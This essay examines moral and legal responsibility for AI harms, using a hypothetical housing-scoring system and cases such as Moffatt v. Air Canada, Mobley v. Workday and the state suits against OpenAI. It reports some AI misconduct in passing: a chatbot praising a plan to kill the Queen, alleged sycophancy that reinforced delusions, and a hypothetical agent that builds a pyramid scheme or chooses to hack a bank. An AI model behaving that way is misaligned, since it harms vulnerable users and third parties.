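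Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by which of these views they seem to assume. Sparrow and Heather Roff begin with facts about control and autonomy and find a gap. Himmelreich, John Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld begin with the same kind of facts but doubt there is one. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh begin with our practices and find no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who begins with our practices and believes in a gap. This isn't surprising, because someone who thinks our practices determine who is responsible can always suggest changing them.

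A well-known difficulty for Strawson's view is that four-year-olds wouldn't become responsible in the way adults are if everyone started blaming them as if they were adults. His defenders usually answer that blame must also be fitting. But to decide whether it is fitting to blame a caseworker for approving a score, we would surely ask what she knew and what else she could have done. So control and foresight still matter, and we couldn't close a responsibility gap just by agreeing to blame whoever clicked "approve".

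### Taking responsibility by choice

Some philosophers think that people can close a responsibility gap voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens have proposed that someone could accept the blame in advance for whatever a machine does. In earlier work, Kiener argued that a person in a suitable position can also accept it afterwards, just by saying so.

One objection is that nobody can become responsible by saying they are. Suppose the association's director says she takes full responsibility for the letter. This gives the tenant someone to question and commits the director to putting things right. But if she did nothing wrong, her announcement can't make her guilty, just as a false confession can't make an innocent man a thief. It seems that people can take on a duty to explain and repair, but can't choose to deserve blame.

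Kiener can now reply that if many people are already answerable for the letter, the director isn't creating responsibility from nothing. By volunteering, she lets others hold her to account without singling her out arbitrarily. *Responsibility beyond Control* makes a related claim about the future, that people can take responsibility for things still beyond their control.

Trystan Goetze thinks that developers owe a response of this kind because they are morally entangled with what they made. Parents might feel something similar when their six-year-old breaks a neighbour's window. They usually apologise and pay for the glass, even if they were watching the child carefully.

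People in charge could also avoid responsibility by making others accept it. If the association made every caseworker sign a form accepting responsibility for the system's letters, the form would protect the director at the expense of people who can't inspect the system or switch it off. Whoever takes responsibility should at least have the power to correct what went wrong.

### Whether a gap would matter

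Königs argues that responsibility gaps needn't worry us much, even if they exist. One worry is that people who can't be responsible for harm will have no incentive to prevent it. He answers that gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, so we can still blame and punish careless people and make them pay compensation. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage they weren't to blame for.

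This answer is right about what careless people deserve, but it may rely on others finding out more than they can. A tenant who gets a harmful letter can't easily tell whether the developer tested the system properly. If careless developers can pass for careful ones, they have little incentive to take care, even though they are fully responsible. The solution is access to records of what the developer did, rather than a new theory of responsibility.

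Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. He points out that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives deserve, among other things, to know why someone died, and monuments seem a poor substitute for that. But if Kiener is right, somebody can owe them that explanation without being to blame.

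Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless gap is a contradiction. A hurricane at sea may bother nobody, but the word "calamity" implies suffering and loss. Champagne thinks that "responsibility gap" likewise implies a problem. However, Königs could drop the term and say only that sometimes nobody is to blame. We would still have to ask whether this is bad, and a definition can't settle that.

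Champagne also discusses an analogy by Huzeyfe Demirtas, who likewise thinks that worries about gaps are exaggerated. In the analogy, a soldier takes every reasonable precaution and shoots an arrow, which kills someone. Demirtas thinks the soldier isn't responsible for the death, and that the same would be true if he had used an AI system that unexpectedly malfunctioned. Champagne answers that an arrow doesn't make decisions. He instead compares autonomous machines to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cartoon cowboys, and asks whether we would give police officers a gun whose bullets could choose their own direction.

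We obviously wouldn't, but this suggests we would blame whoever issued the guns. Champagne's argument is also about machines autonomous in a very strong sense, close to having free will. He says that if a manufacturer had some input into a particular act, the machine wasn't truly autonomous. The housing system's developer chose its training data and rewarded it for certain answers, so by this standard the system's letter to Dean doesn't create a responsibility gap.

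*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Perhaps a caseworker with one flat for two desperate families would be glad to let a machine choose. But the families might reasonably want to know that a person had considered them.

### What a lack of comprehension tells a developer

Matthias says that the responsibility gap does not depend on whether machines are really intelligent, because it concerns the people involved. But what those people know about a system's understanding affects what they can foresee.

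Suppose the association sees a new caseworker excuse a tenant who fell behind on rent while in hospital. It can expect her to excuse another tenant whose bank froze his account by mistake, because she presumably grasps that neither of them could help it. A developer whose system is competent without comprehending can't expect the same of its system, which may be responding only to the word "hospital". The developer therefore knows that the system is especially likely to fail when a case differs from its training data in a way that matters, and that it may sound just as confident then as it usually does.

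A high average score does little to reduce this risk. If 50 of 10,000 applicants have unusual circumstances, a system could misjudge all 50 and still be right 99.5% of the time. Developers of ordinary tools also have to test them, but engineers usually know which conditions put the most strain on a bridge. The cases that a system without comprehension gets wrong may look easy to people. It could handle a long letter from a tenant's solicitor perfectly and then misjudge the frozen bank account, so testers can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult.

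This makes the usual duties to test, limit and warn more specific. Kiener thinks that testers should include unusual situations, users should keep a system within its prescribed limits, and designers should make its risks clear. The housing system's developer should ask caseworkers and tenants' advisers for cases that last year's files don't contain, such as a tenant whose rent went missing because the association printed the wrong account number. The developer should then check whether the system's answers depend on the reasons or only on familiar words.

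Testers can't anticipate every case, so the developer also has to limit what the system can do in unfamiliar ones. The developer shouldn't rely on the system to detect these cases. A fixed rule could instead send every message that mentions violence, a death or a bank error to a caseworker. The limits should be strictest where a mistake is hardest to undo. The association can reverse a wrongful refusal if the flat is still empty, but it can't take back information Dean has already read.

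Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, so requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. Its programmers instead made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. The housing developer could similarly make the system hold back a letter whenever there is doubt. But the association already employs caseworkers, so it can't say that nobody was available to check.

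The caseworker must also see more than the system's summary. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who decide whether to fire by looking at icons drawn by an AI system. If an icon wrongly marks a friendly plane as an enemy, giving the pilot the final decision doesn't help much. Giving a caseworker the final decision doesn't help much either if the caseworker sees "routine request for new locks" and not the tenant's message.

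Sparrow thinks that telling buyers about a limitation passes responsibility to them, and Matthias says in a note that a maker may be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers. But the association can't use a notice that the system "can make mistakes". A useful warning would be that nobody has tested the system on messages about violence, and that its thoughtful explanations are not evidence that it will handle them well. Even this wouldn't fully excuse a developer that knew the association had too few staff to act on the warning.

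These duties apply even if no one knows whether the system understands. A developer that isn't sure has to allow for the possibility that the system doesn't understand, because tenants will suffer if the developer guesses wrong. A developer that sincerely believes its system understands has an excuse only if it had good evidence, and fluent answers aren't good evidence.

Honest ignorance can still excuse people, as it might once have excused developers who were surprised that narrow training had broad effects. Developers may also be innocent if the original model's supplier hid a fault from them, or if they searched carefully for failures of a known kind and missed one that reasonable tests wouldn't have found. How much testing is reasonable depends on the stakes, so a system that only books plumbers needs less than one that decides who gets a home.

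In these cases the developer would still owe the tenant an explanation, because it built the system that harmed her. It can't excuse itself by saying that nobody can predict what language models will do, because if it believed that, it shouldn't have let one send letters to Dean.

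## How responsibility divides among data curators, developers and deployers

Responsibility rarely falls on the developer alone. Suppose one of the landlords whose files were used to train the housing system had evicted tenants born abroad after one missed payment, but other tenants only after three. The curator labelled every evicted tenant a bad payer and didn't document the policy. The developer trained the system to predict those labels and tested only its overall accuracy. The association then stopped having caseworkers check refusals. The files don't list anyone's country of birth, but the system picks up the pattern from names and earlier addresses. It refuses an applicant with a foreign name who missed one month's rent while in hospital.

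Everyone involved has a partial excuse. The curator didn't refuse anybody, the developer had never heard of the policy, and the association relied on a system that had passed its test.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks that blaming whoever is in charge, or the whole group, distorts responsibility. He would ask what each person caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In the 1990s Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, where people can also dismiss a failure as a bug or blame the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the writers who emphasise answerability, which people overlook if they ask only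 who must pay compensation.

In the problem of many hands, several people may meet the conditions for blame, at least partly, and the difficulty is finding out who they are and what each should answer for. This differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody meets those conditions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, conflate the two problems when they write that an AI agent's failure is "everyone's and no one's". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing when people act together.

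Some of the usual excuses are weak. The main example in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses the curator because a rival would have sold the same files, it excuses the rival too, and so on until nobody is responsible. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked all their options. Even if the association had to save money, it didn't have to do so by cutting back on checking refusals.

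Thompson concedes that a disaster can be far worse than the combined faults of everyone who contributed to it. That is true, but it doesn't mean that some blame is left over. If a man drops a cigarette and burns down a forest, we don't need to find another culprit just because the damage is so much greater than his fault.

### What each party controls

Curators choose which records to include, decide what the labels mean and describe where the data came from. They often know more about the records than anyone who uses them later. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) points out that computer systems often become biased because they learn from people's biased decisions. In the housing files, the label "bad payer" partly reflects what the landlord did. One sentence about the eviction policy would have warned the developer, but such sentences are easy to leave out because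 the files look complete without them.

Curators can also withdraw bad data, though this may come too late. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took down 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that researchers had built by automatically collecting pictures from the internet for a long list of nouns. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found that some of the nouns used to label pictures were racist and sexist slurs. The dataset's creators said that it was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to check by eye. They asked everyone to delete their copies, but couldn't force anyone to do so or undo what models had already learned.

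Developers choose what a system learns to predict. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a healthcare algorithm that helped decide which American patients got extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs, which biased the system against Black patients. The housing developer made a similar mistake by using evictions as a stand-in for missed rent.

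The developer's test couldn't reveal the mistake because the test labels came from the same eviction policy as the labels the system had learned from. If the system matched 94% of the labels in files it hadn't seen, it did so partly by copying that policy. Even separate accuracy figures for tenants born abroad might have looked fine. The developer needed to compare the scores with the rent ledgers, which it already had, and to tell the association which groups it hadn't checked.

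Deployers decide what a system is for. The association could have used a high score as a reason to offer an applicant a benefits adviser instead of refusing her a flat. It also decides whether a person reviews refusals and whether applicants can appeal. Appeals help the association as well as the applicant, because they can reveal faults in the system. Ten complaints from people who had each missed a single payment would have suggested that something was wrong, if somebody had read them together.

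### Whether writing down values makes their authors more answerable

Some developers now publish the values they train their models towards. Anthropic published a constitution for its models in January 2026, and OpenAI published a revised Model Spec in October. Both documents describe how the company wants its models to behave and leave much to the model's judgment.

Such a document seems to make its authors more answerable. Authors who instruct a model to treat people fairly can't easily say that unfairness never occurred to them. Outsiders can also compare the document with the model's behaviour. The authors have to defend what they wrote if the housing system refused the applicant because it followed the document. If the refusal went against the document, the developer has to explain why the training failed and why nobody noticed.

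A party can be more answerable without being more to blame. Hilbert proposes that the more specifically someone intended an output, the more responsible they are for it. A developer that wrote "give lower scores to people with foreign names" would be responsible for those lower scores. One that wrote "be fair" would not have chosen any particular refusal, but it should still have checked how the model applied the word "fair".

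A developer that doesn't write down its values still shapes the model's values by deciding which answers to reward, and those values are then harder to inspect. Hilbert's rule also holds people responsible for what they should have known, so a developer isn't fully excused by leaving its values vague or unwritten. A developer that publishes its values and gets something wrong may be less to blame than one that never thought about them, even though critics will find the first developer's mistakes more easily.

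In the housing case, the firm that trained the original model probably wrote the document, and that firm had never heard of the association. Whoever wrote it would be responsible for how the model generally treats people, but not for the decision to predict evictions.

### The person nearest to the decision

Although the association has dropped human review, a caseworker's name still appears at the bottom of each refusal letter. The applicant will probably complain to her first, and the association may be happy to let her take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened.

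Medsker and Virmani write that a company selling a system as autonomous implies that it needs little human help, though such systems often depend on annotators, moderators and junior operators on short contracts. The claim hides these workers' labor but leaves them exposed to liability when something goes wrong.

Bringing back human review wouldn't necessarily help. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) argues that a reviewer needs output she can understand, enough knowledge of how the system works, the ability to weigh moral and legal issues, and enough time. Without output she can understand, she can explain why the association uses the system but can't justify a particular decision. A caseworker who gets only a score of 0.71 and two minutes per file can't review the decision properly, so her main role is to take the blame. But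 she deserves some of the blame if she has the full file, an hour to review it and the authority to overrule the score, and still approves the refusal without reading the file.

### Dividing responsibility for the refusals

We can divide responsibility in the housing case by asking what each party contributed, what it could foresee and how much prevention would have cost. Suppose the old eviction policy leads the system to wrongly refuse 100 applicants in a year. The last column shows how many of those refusals each party could have prevented if the other two had behaved as they did.

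| | Contribution | Foresight | Cost of prevention | Preventable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | Labelled evicted tenants as bad payers and left out the policy | Knew about the policy | A few days to relabel the files from the rent ledgers | 100 |
| Developer | Predicted evictions and tested only overall accuracy | Didn't know about the policy, but knew that old records are often biased | A week to compare scores with rent payments, group by group | 90 |
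| Association | Dropped human review | Knew that nobody would catch mistakes, but not which ones to expect | A caseworker's salary | 60 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 250, although only 100 people were refused, because more than one party could have prevented most of these refusals. For at least 50 of them, any one of the three could have done so. As shares of the harm, the figures are 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and they need not add up to one.

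Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use simpler examples in which factories pollute a river and 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. If two factories each dump 10 kilograms, either could have saved the fish by holding back. If they each dump 20 kilograms at the same time, neither could have saved the fish alone. The shares of the harm that each factory could have prevented add up to two in the first case and zero in the second. The zero doesn't show that both factories are innocent because, as Thompson says, an act can still count as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient cause.

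Blame also depends on more than the last column. The curator seems most to blame because it knew about the policy and could have corrected the labels cheaply. The developer was careless about a well-known kind of mistake. The association's safeguard would have cost the most and caught the fewest errors, which counts in the association's favour, but the association also decided to refuse people without anyone looking at their files.

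These judgments would change with the facts. If the curator had lied to the developer that the labels came from rent payments, the developer would have a better excuse and the curator would be more to blame. If the association had ignored twenty complaints, it would be much more to blame, but the curator's blame would stay the same.

### How people assign blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in which British and American participants read about bank accounts being hacked after a user and an AI system interacted. They rated how far each of several parties caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how far it could have foreseen them. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. Between 50 and 90 participants read each version of the story.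 These are the average blame ratings from two of the experiments.

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| The user told the AI to hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
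| The user asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The ratings in the last row add up to about 187, so participants didn't treat blame as a fixed sum. But mentioning the developer seemed to reduce blame for the user, whose rating fell from 50 to 36. In that version he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. The AI's rating didn't change reliably.

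Another experiment described the AI as a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's blame was only 28, although he had made the same request. The exact differences are uncertain because these comparisons are between different groups in separate experiments. If the effect is real, though, an organisation might look less guilty just by naming more of its suppliers.

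People also judged humans more harshly than AI systems for the same choice. In a version with the roles swapped, where an AI asked for money and a man decided to hack the bank, the man's blame score was 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. However, the user got the least blame when the AI chose the method, so the results don't suggest that people always blame the nearest human. People might blame a caseworker more than they blamed the user in the story because they would expect her to check decisions as part of her job.

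Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a known danger or hadn't tested enough to find one. Most of us would think it worse to knowingly release a dangerous system, but the two stories also differed in other ways. Carro and Lagnado say their findings run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. The findings show that people readily find someone to blame, but people could be wrong about who deserves it.

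### Grading responsibility by intention

Hilbert thinks we can divide responsibility by tracing the human intentions behind a system. The scheme has five layers, which fit the housing case roughly as follows.

| Layer | What people decide | Housing case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should aim for | The developer has it predict evictions |
| 1. Training | Which data and corrections shape it | The developer trains it on the curator's labels |
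| 2. Deployment | Where to use it and with what safeguards | The association uses it to refuse people without review |
| 3. Use | What to ask it | A caseworker submits the applicant's file |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Nobody at the association reads the complaints |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the party made the decision itself, whether the decision caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility follows. A party is most culpable if it intended the harm, less so if it knew the harm would happen, less still if it was reckless, and least if it was negligent. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses how the die is weighted, though not how any throw lands, and is responsible for the risks that the weighting creates.

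The scheme is useful because it directs attention to decisions that people made long before anything went wrong. It also allows responsibility to shift from one party to another. In Hilbert's example, a user asks a chatbot about a school shooting, then searches for a map of a particular school and for local gun shops, and the chatbot fails to flag the sequence. If the company that built the chat interface had removed the model's memory between messages, that company would bear more of the responsibility and the model's developer less.

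However, finding an intention at every layer doesn't show that anyone intended or foresaw the harm. The curator intended to sell some files, and the worst thing it did was leave out a sentence. Responsibility in cases like this depends much more on negligence than on intention. The scheme also puts data selection in the developer's layer, which makes it easy to miss a separate curator who knew something the developer didn't. Hilbert recognises that responsibility is hard to trace through several companies, and that opaque models, slow courts and harms that appear only after release make this harder.

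Hilbert also wants each party to have a proportional share, which suits compensation better than blame, since blame isn't a fixed sum.

### A claimed proof that responsibility can't be divided

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI systems, nobody can divide responsibility acceptably. They require a division to meet four conditions:

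- Only parties that causally contributed to an outcome are responsible for it.
- No party's share is greater than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
- At least one party's share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns feedback loops. For example, the housing system's scores might influence a caseworker's decisions while her decisions influence its later scores. Let n be the number of parties in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI systems. Let Λ measure the AI's autonomy, from 0 to 1. It combines how often the AI acts in ways its supervisor wouldn't approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. (With several AI systems, the lowest value counts.) Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second condition, the shares can then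 add up to at most

n(1 − Λ)

The limit, n(1 − Λ), is less than one whenever Λ > 1 − 1/n. With three parties and Λ = 0.7, it is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. The shares in the housing case added up to 2.5, and if shares of blame don't need to add up to anything, nothing is missing when three parties each have a share of 0.3. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility leaves a gap in governance, and that requiring a lower total would only move the threshold. They also appeal to the legal rule that each of several wrongdoers can be liable for all of an indivisible harm. But that rule seems to support the opposite view, since it lets each party be fully liable.

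The foresight condition is even harder to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee only a one-in-six chance of the death, but he is surely more than one-sixth responsible for it.

The proof also gives no responsibility to anyone outside the loop. It takes the behaviour of everything inside the loop as given and considers outcomes that depend only on that behaviour. This leaves out the curator and the developer, who made the system behave as it does, so the proof is a poor basis for concluding that responsibility has gone missing.

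The limit on foresight also has a problem, because the main argument leaves out how common the outcome is, although a bound in the paper's appendix includes it. If the system refuses 40% of applicants with foreign names, the association can predict such a refusal with a probability of 0.4 from that figure alone, however opaque the system is. With Λ = 0.7, the theorem would cap that probability at 0.3.

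Even under its own assumptions, the theorem doesn't apply to the housing case as described, because the files and the system pass in one direction, from the curator to the association, and Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt such arrangements. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, but acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

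Jiang and Naumov prove nearly the opposite for parties that each act once, in turn, knowing what the earlier ones did. They count someone as responsible for a harm if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen. Sometimes nobody could have guaranteed that, but someone could have ensured that somebody would be responsible if the harm happened. For example, if a conference paper goes unreviewed, the reviewer assigned to it is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the missing review. These are the first two levels of responsibility, and Jiang and Naumov show that with n parties, someone is always responsible at one of the first n levels.

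The director who ended human review without assigning anyone else to handle mistakes is in much the same position as the chair. But this model of responsibility depends on later parties knowing what earlier ones did, and the developer couldn't know what the curator had left out. Good records are therefore needed both to make this kind of responsibility possible and to trace it afterwards.

Thompson recommends appointing people in advance to look for faults in how an organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it is clear who is to blame. They need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the people who know most about an organisation usually work there and have friends to protect. At the association, the person appointed should be able to read the complaints, see the original files and suspend the system,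 and shouldn't report to the manager who saved money by ending the reviews.

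## How the law assigns responsibility without settling whether machines understand

A tenant can sue over a harmful letter without knowing how to divide the blame among the curator, the developer and the association. She only needs a legal rule that makes one of them pay. Under fault liability, people must pay for harm they caused intentionally or carelessly. Under strict liability, they must pay for certain kinds of harm even without fault. Under vicarious liability, one party, usually an employer, must pay for a wrong someone else committed while working for it.

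### Providers, deployers and defective software in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes duties that apply before anyone comes to harm. It divides them mainly between providers, who develop a system and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who can get essential public benefits. If the association let homes in the EU on behalf of a public authority, its scoring system would probably count as high-risk.

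| | Provider (the developer) | Deployer (the association) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examine the training data for likely biases and gaps | Make sure that the data it enters are relevant |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Give the job to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Information | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions and tell applicants that it uses the system |
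| After release | Monitor the system and correct faults | Keep logs, and suspend use if a serious risk appears |

The Act has no separate role for a curator, so the provider has to find out where the records came from. A deployer can also become a provider. If the association bought a general chatbot to answer questions about repairs and then used it to score applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use.

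These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028.

An injured person in the EU can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she may only have to show that one is likely, and the manufacturer must then prove otherwise. The firm that trained the original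 model could also be liable if its model was the defective part.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence resembles Matthias's argument that makers can't foresee what learning machines will do, but it is much harder to satisfy because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the developer foresaw.

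The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The tenant might have a claim against the developer if Dean attacked her after reading the system's letter. The applicant whom the system refused because of her foreign name would have no claim under the Directive, because it doesn't cover discrimination alone. Her moral complaint may be just as strong, but she would have to rely on laws against discrimination.

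### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, in a lawsuit over harm by the system, that it caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI mentions autonomy and inference but not understanding, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by showing that its system had understood what it was doing.

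The law changes less than it may seem to. In its analysis of an earlier draft, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case. Two business groups objected that the draft might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows such evidence.

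In California, the housing developer could therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the letter to Dean, or that the association had ignored its instructions, but it couldn't argue that the system's autonomy alone excused it. This is close to the view of philosophers who answer Matthias by asking whether people took care over risks they could foresee.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee's only example of a defendant who had tried this defence was Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page saying that the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduction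 and didn't get it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A BBC report quoted by the California committee attributes that phrase to the airline, but it was Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that the airline hadn't explained. He rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

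Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The decision didn't depend on what the chatbot understood, and the airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The airline's argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. This was a small-claims decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

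### Workday and the applicants it screened

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected for all of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

American laws against employment discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in these laws that distinguishes between giving that job to software and giving it to a person. Her ruling depended on the job Workday was allegedly given, so she didn't have to consider whether the software understood the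 applications.

The court considered Workday's intention. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. It let his disparate impact claims proceed, which allege that a practice excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, whatever anyone intended. An applicant harmed by the housing system's copied eviction policy would probably want to bring this kind of claim, since neither the developer nor the association meant to exclude people born abroad.

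Lin used a hypothetical case to explain why the law should cover vendors. A vendor knows that its tool will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who buy it don't. The employers aren't guilty of intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable for it if the law didn't cover the vendor. The vendor would obviously still be morally responsible, so the gap would be only in the law.

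One difficulty is that agents normally act under the control of whoever they work for, but employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its recommendations. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep enough control because they can cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results or overrule them. Chang would not extend this liability to a vendor that supplies only a tool, such as a database that stores applications without scoring them. If housing law had a similar rule about agents, the housing developer would be in Workday's position, because its system scores people.

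The rulings so far concern what Mobley has alleged and don't decide whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join his age-discrimination claim. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but people like Mobley can still sue. In June 2026 the court rejected most of Workday's latest challenges, according to the law firm FMG Law.

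### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of negligence and of unfair and deceptive business practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the other claims. Florida alleges OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable even though the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters.

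In October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their unproven allegations that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

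Most of the claims are about what OpenAI did, such as how it tested and advertised ChatGPT and whether it warned people. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its law on business practices. A violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is close to the epistemic condition for blame.

One of Florida's claims does depend partly on what ChatGPT is like. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as having human characteristics by having it use "I" and emotional language. If ChatGPT had the feelings it expresses, this presentation would be at least partly true. But OpenAI is unlikely to argue in its defense that ChatGPT cares about its users, so the court could probably decide the claim without settling whether ChatGPT has feelings.

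### Wrongs that require a state of mind

The Florida Attorney General's Office also says that state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs. The lack of a guilty mind can matter much more in criminal cases, because many crimes require intention or knowledge. Some civil wrongs do too. To win a fraud claim against Air Canada, Moffatt would have had to show that someone at the airline knew the chatbot's answer was false or didn't care whether it was true.

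*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers crimes in which the machine acts and no person has the required intention. For example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the people the agent hired may not know what they are involved in. The agent can't be guilty because the law treats it as software or property.

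If someone deliberately uses an innocent person to commit a crime, English courts treat the user as the offender. In an old case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder and she wasn't. Similarly, someone who tells an AI agent to swindle pensioners can be guilty of fraud whether or not the agent understands what fraud is.

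Encouraging a crime is a harder case. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot he planned to kill the Queen. It called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could carry it out. He later got into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a person who said these things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime, since a few words can be enough if the speaker intends to encourage. The chatbot's words could have the same effect on Chail without anybody having that intention. Whether the chatbot understood Chail seems morally important, but the judge did not decide whether it was culpable.

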